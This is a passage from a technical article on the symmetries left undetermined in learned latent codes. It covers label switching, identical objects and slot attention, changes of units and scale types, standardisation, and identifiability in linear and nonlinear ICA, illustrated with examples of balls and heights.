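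p(x) = ½ N(x; μ₁, 1) + ½ N(x; μ₂, 1).

If centres of 1 and 3 fit the data, then μ = (1, 3) and μ = (3, 1) fit equally well, because exchanging the two terms leaves the sum unchanged. Statisticians call this label switching.

Interchangeable labels cause trouble when an analyst averages over solutions. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution assigns a probability to every parameter value in light of the data. If the analyst's prior assumptions also treat the groups alike, the posterior has two equal peaks, one near (1, 3) and one near (3, 1). The average of μ₁ is then about ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and so is the average of μ₂. The two averages are exactly equal because swapping μ₁ and μ₂ leaves the posterior unchanged. The analyst would therefore report two identical groups centred at 2, although neither group is centred there. With k groups there are k! peaks, and every reported mean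 is the average of all k centres.

As Nishihara, Minka and Tarlow (2013) point out in *Detecting Parameter Symmetries in Probabilistic Models*, more data narrow both peaks but remove neither. In the example, the standard deviation of μ₁ stays near 1 however large the sample is, because half the probability remains at 1 and half at 3. Having two peaks doesn't make predictions of new data worse, because both imply the same density.

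Whether an analyst notices the problem depends on the algorithm. According to Nishihara and colleagues, mean-field approximations tend to settle on one peak, which gives reasonable estimates but understates the uncertainty. Expectation propagation, another approximate method, may cover several peaks at once and return a useless mean. Averaging latent codes across training runs can also give a useless result. If two runs list the balls at heights 1 and 3 in opposite orders, the average of their codes is (2, 2), which wrongly places both balls at height 2.

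Even knowing the exact parameters may not be enough to determine the labels. Brault, Keribin and Mariadassou (2017), in *Consistency and Asymptotic Normality of Latent Blocks Model Estimators*, study a model that simultaneously groups the rows and columns of a table, such as the viewers and films in a table of ratings. Suppose there are two equally common groups of viewers and two groups of films. The first group of viewers has taste α₁ for the first group of films and α₂ for the second, and the other viewers have the reverse. If the films split evenly between their groups, swapping both the viewer labels and the film labels leaves every parameter unchanged, so the best assignment of viewers and films to groups is not unique even under the true parameters. If instead a third of the films belong to the first group and two thirds to the second, the swap changes these proportions, and someone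 who knows the true parameters can tell the two labellings apart.

Knowing the balls' masses determines their order if the masses differ, say 1 and 3 kg, but not if they are equal. Brault and colleagues prove that parameters with such a symmetry have measure zero, so a parameter drawn at random would almost never have one. But physical objects are not drawn at random, and a box of billiard balls has this symmetry because the balls are made to have the same mass.

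### One reordering for all pictures, or a different one for each

Label switching applies the same permutation across the whole dataset, and so does the order in which an encoder outputs the heights of differently coloured balls. Some permutation P satisfies ẑ = Pz for every picture, so a researcher who finds P from a few labelled examples can undo it everywhere. For example, if two pictures show balls at heights (1, 3) and (2, 5) and the encoder returns (3, 1) and (5, 2), swapping the two coordinates corrects both codes.

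If the encoder returns (1, 3) and (5, 2) instead, no single relabelling works, because swapping the dimensions corrects the second code but makes the first wrong. The permutation depends on the picture, so ẑ = P(x)z. Every code is still a correct list of heights, but the first dimension describes one ball in some pictures and the other ball in the rest. Its average over the dataset and its correlation with any other variable therefore mix the two balls.

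Disconnected data can cause this even when the balls look different, but relabelling each region separately then repairs the code. In experiments by Lachapelle and colleagues, recovery scores fell when the data were disconnected. They also state that their theory doesn't cover objects that look exactly alike, for which connected data are not enough.

### Identical balls and the responsibility problem

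If the balls have the same colour, the rendering function g has no inverse. Mansouri and colleagues prove this for any scene whose picture depends only on the set of objects. The theorems in the earlier sections then don't apply, because their first step uses g⁻¹ to turn pictures back into codes.

An encoder can pick one of the valid orders for each picture, but in general it can't do so continuously. Suppose four identical balls sit at the corners of a square, and the encoder lists them as a, b, c, d, clockwise from the top left. The square then turns slowly clockwise by 90 degrees. If the code changes smoothly, its first entry has to follow ball a to the top right corner, its second has to follow ball b to the bottom right, and so on. After the turn, each ball has taken the place of the next, so the picture is identical to the one at the start. The encoder gives identical pictures the same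 code, so the code's first entry must again hold the position of the top left corner. The code must therefore have jumped at some point during the turn. Researchers call this the responsibility problem, because at the jump each entry becomes responsible for a different ball.

Whether an encoder can list two identical balls in a fixed order without jumps in the code depends on how the balls can move. If they are confined to one vertical line, they can only trade places by passing through each other, so the encoder can list the lower height first and both entries change smoothly. In a plane, the balls can move around each other and trade places with a half-turn. If the encoder lists the lower ball first, the horizontal positions in the code jump when one ball rises past the other.

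These jumps undermine training methods that compare two pictures. Mansouri and colleagues build on a method that Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio published in 2022. That method trains the encoder f on pictures x and x′, taken before and after a change δ to a single property of one object, so that f(x) + δ = f(x′). If g is one-to-one and the changes cover every hidden number, this recovers the code up to permutation, scale and offset. With identical balls, however, a change may also alter the order. If the heights are (1, 3) and the first ball rises by 2.5 metres, an encoder that lists the lower ball first returns (1, 3) and then (3, 3.5). The difference is (2, 0.5) instead of (2.5, 0), as if both balls had moved.

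Mansouri and colleagues measure recovery by the average correlation between learned and true properties after the best overall pairing, and state that with k indistinguishable objects this average is at most 1/k. The value 1/k arises when the encoder lists the balls in random order. If the heights are independent with equal variance σ², the first learned entry equals z₁ in one picture out of k and an unrelated height in the others, so its covariance with z₁ is σ²/k. Both have variance σ², so their correlation is 1/k.

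An encoder that orders the balls systematically can score above 1/k. If two heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the encoder lists the lower one first, its first output has a correlation of about 0.61 with either true height, because a low minimum tends to go with low values of both. An ordinary convolutional network trained on flat shapes scored 0.40, 0.25 and 0.21 for two, three and four objects when the targets were positions. When the targets also included colour, size and rotation, it scored 0.58, 0.42 and 0.27, which are slightly above 1/k. Partial sorting might account for the excess. For both sets of targets, the score falls as objects are added, although each object on its own is no harder to describe.

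### Encoding one object at a time

Mansouri and colleagues address this problem with slot attention, a network component that produces a separate vector, or slot, for each object instead of one long list for the whole scene. The slots start from random values. In each round, the network computes how much each part of the picture should contribute to each slot, with each part's contributions adding up to one across the slots, and then updates the slots. Over several rounds, this divides the picture into regions, ideally with one object in each. The researchers chose a variant that divides the picture more sharply and breaks ties between slots, which lets it represent the jumps that an ordinary network has trouble learning. A small additional network then reduces each slot to a few numbers, such as a position and a colour.

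The training procedure must also identify which object changed between the two pictures. It tries every pairing of a slot i from the first picture with a slot j from the second, and keeps the pair for which slot i plus the change δ comes closest to slot j. Only this pair contributes to the error used to learn the properties. The balls therefore don't need a fixed order, because the procedure only has to match the changed ball across the two pictures.

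Sharing one encoder among all objects also saves data. If four balls have five properties each, the older method needs 20 different kinds of change, one for each property of each ball. With a shared encoder, five are enough, because what the encoder learns about colour from one ball applies to the others. In general, sharing the encoder among k objects reduces the number of kinds of change needed by a factor of k.

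The table gives the scores on flat shapes for two, three and four objects. In the second row, each object had a unique colour or shape, which makes the rendering function one-to-one again. In the third row, the researchers trained slot attention only to rebuild the pictures and used the main directions of variation in its slots as the code.

| Method | Position only | Position, colour, size and rotation |
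|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, unmarked objects | 0.40, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.58, 0.42, 0.27 |
| Ordinary network, marked objects | 0.96, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 |
| Slots, reconstruction only | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 |
| Slots, with matched changes | 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 |

The first two rows use the same network and training method, so the drop comes from the interchangeable objects. The third row suggests that most of the recovery on these pictures is due to the slots rather than the paired changes. Mansouri and colleagues think the reconstruction-only slots did so well because the pictures were simple and the properties varied independently. The paired changes mattered more on three-dimensional scenes with the same properties, where scores were 0.89 to 0.92 with them and 0.64 to 0.78 with reconstruction alone. All of these scenes had at most four objects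 on a plain background.

### Slot identifiability

Mansouri and colleagues took the division into objects from *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), which gives conditions under which an encoder must separate objects without labels. Brady and colleagues call a code slot-identifiable if for every true block z_k there is exactly one learned slot j, and an invertible function h_k, with ẑ_j = h_k(z_k) for every scene. The learned slot must contain everything about its object and nothing about the others, but it may describe the object in any coordinates.

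Their theorem assumes that each pixel in the pictures depends on at most one object, and that an object's pixels don't split into two groups that carry separate information. The encoder must be invertible and output no more numbers than the scene requires, and its decoder must let at most one slot affect each pixel. Suppose such an encoder used part of a slot for a second object. The slot would then lack room for all of the first object, so some of that object's information would have to go into another slot. Because the object's pixels share information, some pixel would then depend on two slots, which the decoder doesn't allow. The argument needs no assumption about how the objects vary, so it holds even if cups usually appear on tables.

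In this definition, j depends on k but not on the scene, so one permutation must fit the whole dataset. A single permutation did fit in the first set of experiments, where the data were long vectors and each true block produced its own 20 entries. The position of those entries identified the block, so Brady and colleagues could pair learned slots with true ones once for all the data. They then trained three existing kinds of model, including slot attention, on pictures of two to four simple shapes. In these pictures a shape can appear anywhere, and exchanging two slots leaves the picture unchanged, so the permutation varied from picture to picture. They therefore searched for the best pairing separately in each picture.

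A high score in the second set of experiments means that each object has a slot to itself, though not necessarily the same slot in every picture. Pairing by picture is also more lenient, because it uses the true answer to choose the order. For two heights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fixed guesses ⅓ and ⅔, paired with the heights in the better-fitting order, account for a third of the variance without using the picture at all. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover a decoder that ignores the order of its slots, because such a decoder is not invertible. They expect the theorem to extend to this case but leave the proof to future work.

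### Work since 2023

The first extension allows a pixel to depend on several objects, since real objects cast shadows and reflect each other. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the one-object-per-pixel rule with the weaker requirement that parts of different objects interact in a simpler way than parts of the same object. The complexity of an interaction is the order of the derivatives that link two parts in the rendering function. If different objects interact at most to second order, the picture is the sum of a separate image for each object and polynomial terms of degree at most two that combine objects. The earlier theorems of Brady and colleagues and of Lachapelle and colleagues are the cases of order zero and order one, respectively.

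The researchers trained a flexible model with two penalties, one for letting several slots affect the same pixel and one for storing more information in the code than the picture requires. On scenes with shadows and reflections, a score for how far each pixel depended on a single slot rose from 54.8 per cent without penalties to 83.8 per cent with both. Most of the gain came from the penalty on stored information, which gave 80.3 per cent alone, while the penalty on shared pixels gave 51.6 per cent alone. A decoder that draws every object separately reached 95.3 per cent but could not reproduce the reflections. The theorem still assumes that the rendering function is one-to-one and that the range of scenes is connected, which keeps each slot paired with the same object throughout, and it still does not cover identical objects.

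Wu (2026) drops the one-to-one assumption for decoders made of finitely many linear pieces and hidden numbers that follow a mixture of Gaussians. Under certain conditions, the data then determine the decoder up to an affine change of the code. They also determine, for each picture, the probability of every code that could have produced it. Only recovering a single code per picture still requires a one-to-one decoder. This looks like the right kind of answer for identical balls, since the best possible result there is that (1, 3) and (3, 1) are equally likely.

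However, the conditions exclude that case. Wu's proof requires at least one boundary in the space of pictures where exactly one linear piece of the decoder begins or ends. If swapping two balls never changes the picture, every piece has a counterpart that produces the same pictures from the balls in the opposite order. The two pieces begin and end together, so there is no such boundary. Wu's stronger results also require that no affine change of the code maps the distribution of hidden numbers onto itself, but swapping two balls that behave alike is such a change.

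Other recent definitions keep a single permutation for all inputs. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* defines recovery of whole blocks this way, and Kori and Russo do the same for the equivalence of two world models. They show that if the same relabelling carries over to the states, transitions, actions and goals, then the best plans in one model correspond to the best plans in the other and achieve the same expected utility. They also require that drawing a code and encoding the picture return approximately the same code. With identical objects, this can hold only if the model uses one order per picture, since the encoder can't return both (1, 3) and (3, 1) for the same picture. Kori and Russo leave a full formal treatment, algorithms and experiments for later.

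In systems that act over time, engineers carry the slot order forward from one frame to the next. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a planner that uses slot attention to represent scenes. When the slot model learns from still images, nothing ensures that the slots keep their order between frames, partly because they start from random values. The planner therefore initializes each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, which encourages each slot to stay with its object. Mansouri and colleagues had used the same method, which reduced their search from all pairs of slots to a single pass through the list. Models trained on video, such as Slot Contrast, learn to keep the order themselves.

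Carrying the slots forward from frame to frame keeps their order fixed within an episode. The next episode starts from new random values, so it may list the balls in a different order. A model that predicts motion across episodes therefore has to work for any slot order, as the function F does for the three balls on the table.

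## Rescaled axes: when the unit of measurement is a free choice

Ahuja and colleagues give a change of units, along with reordering, as a standard example of an equivariance. They write that a mechanism derived from Newtonian mechanics may satisfy m(cz) = c·m(z) for a constant c. If so, we could not tell from any video whether the code is in metres or inches. Whether the equation holds depends on which physical constants the mechanism contains.

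### Changing the description and changing the world

*Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) applies physicists' distinction between passive and active symmetries to learned models. A passive symmetry comes from a choice in how someone describes a system, such as the units, the direction of the axes or the order of a list. It holds by definition, because the system doesn't depend on the description. An active symmetry means that if someone changes the objects themselves, their behaviour changes to match. This is a fact about the system, so only observation can establish it. For example, a protein folds the same way whichever coordinates a chemist uses to record its atoms, which is a passive symmetry. If it also folds the same way after the chemist turns it upside down, that is an active symmetry, and it would fail if gravity affected the folding.

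The passive symmetry of units is called units covariance. Both sides of a correct equation have the same units, so the equation stays correct when the units change. This nearly determines how long a ball takes to fall from a height h. The only combination of h, the ball's mass and the gravitational acceleration g that has units of time is √(h/g), so the answer must be α√(h/g), where α is a number without units. The formula gives the same time in inches as in metres if both h and g are converted. Physically doubling the height, however, makes the fall take about 1.41 times as long, because g stays the same.

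Relabelling can also be passive or active. Listing the blue ball before the red one is a passive change, while physically swapping the balls' positions and velocities is an active one. After the swap, the collision goes as before, with the balls exchanged, only if they have the same mass.

For a latent code, the passive symmetry guarantees only that some mechanism m̃ can imitate the original mechanism m in the new units. The change of units is an equivariance of m only if m̃ and m are the same, which requires every constant in m to keep its numerical value. In the group formulation of Villar and colleagues, if a description omits some constant K from the quantities it transforms, only the transformations that leave K unchanged remain symmetries.

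### Newton's laws in inches

A ball rolling freely at constant velocity v moves from x to x + v·dt in a time step dt. With a step of one second, a ball at 20 metres with a velocity of 3 metres per second moves to 23 metres. In inches, it starts at 787.4 with a velocity of 118.1 inches per second and moves to 905.5, which is 23 metres. The mechanism contains no fixed length, so it commutes with the conversion.

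Gravity adds such a constant. If x is a height, the mechanism becomes

x′ = x + v·dt − ½g·dt²
v′ = v − g·dt.

With g = 9.81, a ball released at 20 metres is at 15.1 metres a second later. In inches, the ball starts at 787.4 and should reach 594.3, but a mechanism that still uses 9.81 moves it only to 782.5, or 19.9 metres. The correct value of g in inches is about 386. If we rescale the code by c, m(cz) contains the term −½g·dt² while c·m(z) contains −½cg·dt², and these agree only if c = 1. A learner that knows the number 9.81 and the time step can therefore tell that the code is in metres. A learner that has to estimate g can choose any unit and adjust the number to match, and each of the resulting laws imitates the others.

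In the bouncing-ball example that Ahuja and colleagues use to illustrate their claim, the positions of the surfaces that the balls bounce off matter as well as gravity. Suppose a table has edges at 0 and 2 metres, and a small ball at 1.5 metres rolls towards the far edge at 1 metre per second. It hits the edge and is back at 1.5 metres after one second. A code that doubles every length starts the ball at 3, beyond the edge at 2 that is built into the mechanism. A known ball radius also rules out this rescaling, because it determines how close two balls come before they collide. So the claim holds for bouncing balls only if the learner has to estimate these lengths, or if they are part of the code and change units with everything else.

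A model that respects every change of units can still fail if it lacks a constant that the physics needs. In an experiment by Villar and colleagues, a model predicted the intensity of a hot body's radiation from its temperature, the wavelength, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant, but without Planck's constant. Only one formula built from these inputs has the right units, up to a numerical factor, and it fails at short wavelengths. When the researchers searched for one extra constant of unknown size and units, they found one with the units and roughly the magnitude of a combination of Planck's constant, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant. The model with this extra constant also outperformed an ordinary neural network.

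The data could determine the missing constant because the wavelengths and temperatures came in known units, but a latent code has no known units. Video of a falling ball determines only which value of g goes with which unit of length, such as 9.81 with metres or 386 with inches.

### How many factors are free

In a system with several base units, such as those of length, time and mass, each base unit r has one positive scaling factor λ_r. According to *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions* (2026), a change of units multiplies each variable by a product of powers of these factors, and the variable's dimensions determine the powers. Positions are multiplied by λ_L, velocities by λ_L/λ_T and masses by λ_M. Three factors therefore cover every change of these units, however many numbers describe a scene.

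Known constants reduce the number. Let α be the factor for position and β the factor for velocity in free motion. Converting before and after the step gives the same position only if

αx + βv·dt = α(x + v·dt),

so α = β. With a known time step, position and velocity must share one factor. If the learner doesn't know the time between frames, it can choose α and β separately and use a time step of (α/β)dt.

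If gravity is known but the time between frames is not, one scale factor remains free. Fixing g at 9.81 in the same calculation gives α = β² and a new time step of β·dt. For example, a code can multiply every height by 4 and every velocity by 2 if it also doubles the time step. It then describes a scene four times as large in which everything takes twice as long, and it fits the same video.

Physicists use one unit of length for all objects, but nothing makes a latent code do so. For a known linear mechanism with matrix M, let d_i be the factor for dimension i. Rescaling commutes with M only if

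d_i M_ij = M_ij d_j

for every pair of dimensions, so d_i and d_j must be equal wherever M_ij is not zero. In other words, if one dimension affects another, they share a factor. The sharing also passes along chains: if the first ball affects the second and the second affects the third, all three need the same unit, even though the first and the third never affect each other directly.

Suppose three balls roll freely, each on its own large table, with a known time step. Each ball has one scale factor for its horizontal position and velocity and another for its vertical position and velocity, for a total of six. Now suppose two of the balls share a table, where they can collide at any angle, and the learner estimates their radius. The direction of each push depends on the line between their centres, so the collision rule relates one ball's position to the other's and the horizontal direction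 to the vertical. Their four factors merge into one, leaving three in total with the third ball's two. If all three balls share a table, only one factor remains.

This count assumes that the learner knows how strongly the balls affect each other. In the earlier mechanism, each ball moves a tenth of the way towards the other, so the matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the code gives the red ball's height in metres and the blue ball's in centimetres, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.001) and (10, 0.9) describes the same motion. A learner that considers all matrices can't exclude this one, but knowing that the balls affect each other equally is enough to exclude it, even without knowing how strongly, because 0.001 and 10 are not equal.

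### A group of variables with one shared scale

Assuming that interactions have a common form can constrain dimensions jointly even when the interaction strengths are unknown. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (Morioka and Hyvärinen, 2024) studies data that come in known groups, such as measurements of DNA, RNA and proteins from the same cells. Each group of measurements depends only on its own hidden variables. A variable s_a in one group influences a variable s_b in another through the term λ_ab φ(s_a, s_b) in the log-probability of the data. The strength λ_ab varies from pair to pair, but the function φ is the same for all pairs.

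Their first theorem shows that each group's hidden variables can be recovered up to a permutation and a separate invertible function k_a for each variable. Under further conditions, they show that all variables in a group must share one function k.

Morioka and Hyvärinen compare two variables a and a′ in one group that influence b. If a and a′ have the same value y, their terms differ only by the ratio of their strengths, whatever y and s_b are. The learned model must reproduce this constant ratio with its single function φ̃, even though it represents y as k_a(y) for one variable and k_a′(y) for the other. In the proof, they compare mixed derivatives of the terms, which removes anything that depends on one variable alone. They then make the same comparison for variables that are influenced by the same variable. If k_a and k_a′ were different, the two comparisons together would require φ̃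 to treat cause and effect alike, which the assumptions exclude.

Each variable must therefore share a target with another variable in its group and share an influence with another, and chains of each kind of link must connect the whole group. Under these conditions, the strengths of influence between two groups are known up to a single common factor, the order of the variables, and a possible reversal of all the arrows. If each variable had a separate function, a comparison of two strengths would be hard to interpret.

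The shared function may still be nonlinear, so the group's common scale may be distorted. In the proof, all hidden variables also range over the same interval, which already makes their scales comparable. In the experiments, the researchers measured correlations with the true variables and recovery of the arrows, neither of which directly tests whether the functions are the same.

### Signs, zero points and distortions

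A nonlinear function like k does more than change the unit. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified measurements by the changes that leave their use intact:

| Scale | Changes it allows | Example | A statement that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | multiplication by a positive constant | length in inches or feet | one height is twice another |
| Interval | the same, and adding a constant | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | one rise is twice another |
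| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | one value exceeds another |
| Nominal | any one-to-one substitution | numbers of football players | two labels are the same |

A code recovered up to permutation and positive rescaling combines two of these scales. A dimension's position in the list is nominal, like a player's shirt number, while the value in that position is on a ratio scale. The value is only on an interval scale if it also has an unknown offset, and only on an ordinal scale if an unknown increasing function has distorted it.

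For Stevens, a statistic is appropriate if it is invariant under the changes that the scale allows. Suppose a ball is at heights of 1, 2 and 6 metres in three frames. The median is 2 and the mean is 3. If the code cubes the heights, they become 1, 8 and 216. The median is now 8, which still belongs to the second frame. The mean is 75, but the cube of the old mean is 27. Stevens did not want to ban means on ordinal scales, because they often lead to useful results. The encyclopedia article *Measurement in Science* reports that his classification was widely accepted but that its wider implications were debated.

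The mechanism determines each dimension's scale type, and dimensions that share a unit can have different types. When a ball moves freely, adding a constant to every position does not affect its next step, but adding a constant to its velocity makes it move too far. Position is therefore on an interval scale and velocity on a ratio scale, even though both must be rescaled by the same factor. If gravity is known, position has a free zero but no free unit, a combination that is not among Stevens's four types.

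A learner that doesn't know a constant in a rule can fail to detect a distorted code, because a different value of the constant can make the code fit. Suppose a ball sinks to half its height every second. The logarithm of the height falls by a fixed amount each second instead of halving, so a learner that knows the rule is halving can reject the logarithm as a code. But a learner that knows only that the ball keeps some fixed fraction of its height can use the squared height with a fraction of a quarter, or more generally kz^p, where z is the height and k and p are any positive numbers. This change multiplies the logarithm of the height by p and adds log k, so the logarithm is on an interval scale. Stevens later gave such cases their own type, the logarithmic interval scale.

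A sign flip is not a change of unit, because units of measurement are positive. It is a symmetry of free motion but not of motion under known gravity, and it is ruled out for any dimension that can only be positive, such as a mass or a coefficient in a sparse autoencoder (described later). Some models nevertheless treat sign flips and changes of unit alike. *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML* (Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein, 2026) shows how a model's design can add unintended symmetries, and one cause is the use of polynomials. If a polynomial satisfies p(cx) = c²p(x) for every positive c, it is a multiple of x² and so satisfies the equation for negative c as well. The absolute value satisfies |cx| = c|x| only when c is not negative, but no polynomial equals it. A model that uses polynomials to respect changes of unit may therefore be unable to distinguish up from down.

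Narens and Luce (1986) give a reason why the same few scale types keep appearing. They prove that measurement on the real numbers allows only three types that have many symmetries without being too redundant: the ratio scale, the interval scale and one between them.

### What standardising does to the unit

Engineers often avoid choosing a unit by standardising each dimension. They subtract its mean μ over the dataset and divide by its standard deviation σ, which gives it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a learned entry is cz + d, its mean is cμ + d and its standard deviation is |c|σ, so the standardised value is

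(cz + d − cμ − d) / (|c|σ) = ±(z − μ)/σ.

Standardising cancels the unit and the offset, so only the sign of c remains. Two codes for the same data that differ only in units and zero points therefore agree after standardising, except for possible sign flips.

Standardising replaces the unknown unit with the spread of the dataset. Suppose in one dataset the ball is at 1 metre in half the images and at 3 metres in the other half. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so 3 metres becomes +1. In a second dataset, half the heights are 3 metres and half are 7. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so 3 metres becomes −1. A rise of one metre adds 1 to the standardised value in the first dataset and 0.5 in the second. Measuring in inches would change none of these standardised values, but adding new images could change all of them. To compare values across datasets, an engineer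 has to apply the same μ and σ to both.

Standardising dimensions separately also breaks the factors that a mechanism requires them to share. For free motion, let X and V be the standardised position and velocity. Apart from a constant, the rule becomes

X′ = X + (σ_v/σ_x)V·dt.

If positions have a standard deviation of 2 metres and velocities one of 0.5 metres per second, the coefficient of V·dt is 0.25. The coefficient would be smaller in a dataset with slower balls, although the law of motion is the same.

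Standardising each object's variables separately can also break the symmetry between objects. In the example where two balls each move a tenth of the way towards the other, suppose the red ball's heights have a standard deviation of 1 and the blue ball's have a standard deviation of 2. After separate standardisation, the matrix has rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.9). Swapping the balls no longer commutes with this matrix, so a mechanism that treated both balls alike now appears to treat them differently. Dividing both heights by the same number would have kept the symmetry.

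Villar and colleagues recommend scales consistent with the shared units. An engineer chooses one length L and one time T, rather than a separate σ for every dimension, and divides lengths by L, velocities by L/T and accelerations by L/T² to bring the spreads as close to 1 as these two numbers allow. All components of a velocity get the same scale, because separate scales would generally change the vector's direction. L and T still depend on the dataset, but the relations between position, velocity and acceleration keep their form if the time step and constants such as g are converted too.

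Another approach takes the unit from the input itself. In *Dimensionless machine learning*, Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022) combine the inputs into quantities without units, then train a model on those. For example, if two balls on a shared scale have heights of 1 and 3 metres, the ratio of their heights is 3 in any unit and in any dataset, but it omits the overall size of the scene.

One can also leave a trained model unchanged and average its answers over different descriptions of the same input. This is straightforward for reorderings, since three balls have only six orders. Changes of unit have no such average, because the possible scaling factors run from zero to infinity and no probability distribution treats them all equally. In *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) tested three substitutes on unit changes and on the Lorentz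 transformations of relativity. Two gave no consistent improvement on data like the training data, but reduced errors by orders of magnitude on data far outside that range. The third, which projects the trained model onto the closest function that respects the symmetry, could help in both cases. Models trained from the start on invariant quantities did at least as well as this projection.

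## When order and scale are the only freedom left

A unit is useful only for a dimension that describes one thing. In the earlier code (5, 7) for the heights (1, 3), each entry depended on both balls. Reordering the entries or changing their units doesn't separate the two heights, so a method has to rule out mixing first. Knowing the mechanism does this if none of the mechanism's equivariances mix the dimensions. Other methods assume that the hidden numbers vary independently, record extra information with each image, change one hidden number at a time, or rely on asymmetries in how the hidden numbers are distributed.

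### Two sources in a linear mixture

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent hidden numbers, called sources, from their linear mixtures. Suppose two sensors beside the tracks each record a weighted sum of the two heights, so that x = Mz for an unknown invertible matrix M. The learner chooses a matrix B and computes ẑ = Bx, so ẑ = Az, where A = BM. If the heights are independent, the learner can require the entries of ẑ to be independent too. We then need to determine which matrices A meet this requirement.

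Variances and correlations partly determine A. If we measure each height from its mean, in units of its standard deviation, the covariance matrix of z is the identity I. Other units would only change M. The covariance matrix of Az is then AAᵀ. Whitening means choosing B so that the entries of ẑ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This requires AAᵀ = I, so A must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A diagonal matrix diag(p, s) meets this condition only if p² = s² = 1, so whitening fixes the size of each scale but not its sign. It also doesn't determine the angle of rotation, because AAᵀ = I places only three conditions on the four entries of A.

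If both sources are Gaussian, nothing else in the data reveals the angle. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. After any rotation the density is the same and the entries are still independent.

Suppose instead that each height is spread evenly over its range. With variance 1, each height ranges from −√3 to √3, and the pairs of heights fill a square. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The entries remain uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum of √6, the other must be 0. The learner can detect this and turn the diamond until its sides are parallel to the axes. Eight matrices do this, one for each combination of two orders and four choices of sign.

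An algorithm can find the angle by measuring how far each entry is from Gaussian, for example with the excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, this is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for an evenly spread variable. For y = z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ, it equals −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1.2 along the axes and −0.6 at 45 degrees. The angle at which it is furthest from zero therefore recovers the heights. If both sources are Gaussian, it is zero at every angle.

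### Why at most one source can be Gaussian

The general proof uses the function K₁(t) = log E[exp(itz₁)], where E denotes an average, and the corresponding K₂ for z₂. These functions determine the distributions of the sources, and they are quadratic only for Gaussians. Write c and s for the cosine and sine of the rotation angle, so that ẑ₁ = cz₁ + sz₂ and ẑ₂ = −sz₁ + cz₂. Because the sources are independent, the same function for the pair (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) is

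K₁(ct₁ − st₂) + K₂(st₁ + ct₂).

If ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are also independent, this must be a function of t₁ plus a function of t₂. Differentiating once with respect to each must therefore give zero:

cs[K₂″(st₁ + ct₂) − K₁″(ct₁ − st₂)] = 0.

If neither c nor s is zero, K₁″ and K₂″ must be equal at every pair of arguments. Since the two arguments can vary separately, both second derivatives are constant, so K₁ and K₂ are quadratic and both sources are Gaussian. So if at most one source is Gaussian, c or s must be zero, and the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees, which can only swap entries and flip signs.

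With more sources, the same calculation gives each non-Gaussian source its own dimension, but any Gaussian sources may stay mixed with each other. Xi and Bloem-Reddy trace the theorem to Comon, who published it in 1994.

Independence cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the latent variables. If the red and blue heights are independent, they remain independent when the blue height is listed first and measured in inches, and the red height is measured downwards in centimetres. Nelson and colleagues add that there is no reasonable way to choose an order or a sign, such as whether an object's horizontal position should increase to the left or to the right.

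ICA also recovers whatever is independent, which may not be what a researcher wants. If a spring connects the balls, ICA can again return the sum and difference of their heights.

### Nonlinear mixtures and the identifiable variational autoencoder

A camera image is a nonlinear mixture of the heights, and for such mixtures independence rules out very little. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) gives a construction that shows why. Applied to two heights spread evenly between 0 and 1, it converts each to a standard Gaussian variable, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts each entry back. The heights (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). The entries stay independent at every step, and the last step spreads them evenly between 0 and 1 again. Rotating the heights directly would move the corners of the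 square they fill, but this nonlinear map sends the square onto itself. The new code therefore fills the same square as the heights, although each of its entries depends on both balls.

The same construction works for independent sources with any continuous distributions, and a 1999 theorem by Hyvärinen and Pajunen extends it to dependent sources. To recover the sources, the learner therefore needs either a restricted decoder or more information.

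A variational autoencoder learns a decoder and a distribution of codes that together reproduce the distribution of the data. The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues also uses an observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of recording. The numbers in a code are independent given u, and their distributions change with u while the decoder stays the same.

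Suppose the camera records several sessions, and the spread of each ball's heights differs between sessions. The density of an image in a session is the density of its heights multiplied by a factor for how much the rendering function stretches or compresses space there. This factor may be very complicated, but it cancels when we compare the density of the same image in two sessions. If the heights are Gaussian with mean zero and variance σᵢ²(u), the comparison gives

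log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + constant,

where λᵢ = 1/(2σᵢ²(u₀)) − 1/(2σᵢ²(u)). Every model that fits the data must agree on the left side. Three sessions provide two such equations, and if the λs differ suitably, we can solve them for the squares of the heights:

z₁² = aẑ₁² + bẑ₂² + e,

with a similar equation for z₂².

We still need to show that either a or b is zero. The left side reaches its minimum along the line z₁ = 0. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum only at the point ẑ = (0, 0), and a smooth invertible change of code can't turn a line into a point. If either were negative, the right side would have no minimum. So z₁² depends on only one learned entry. Both squares have a minimum of zero, so e = 0 and that entry must be a constant multiple of z₁, which leaves only order, scale and sign undetermined.

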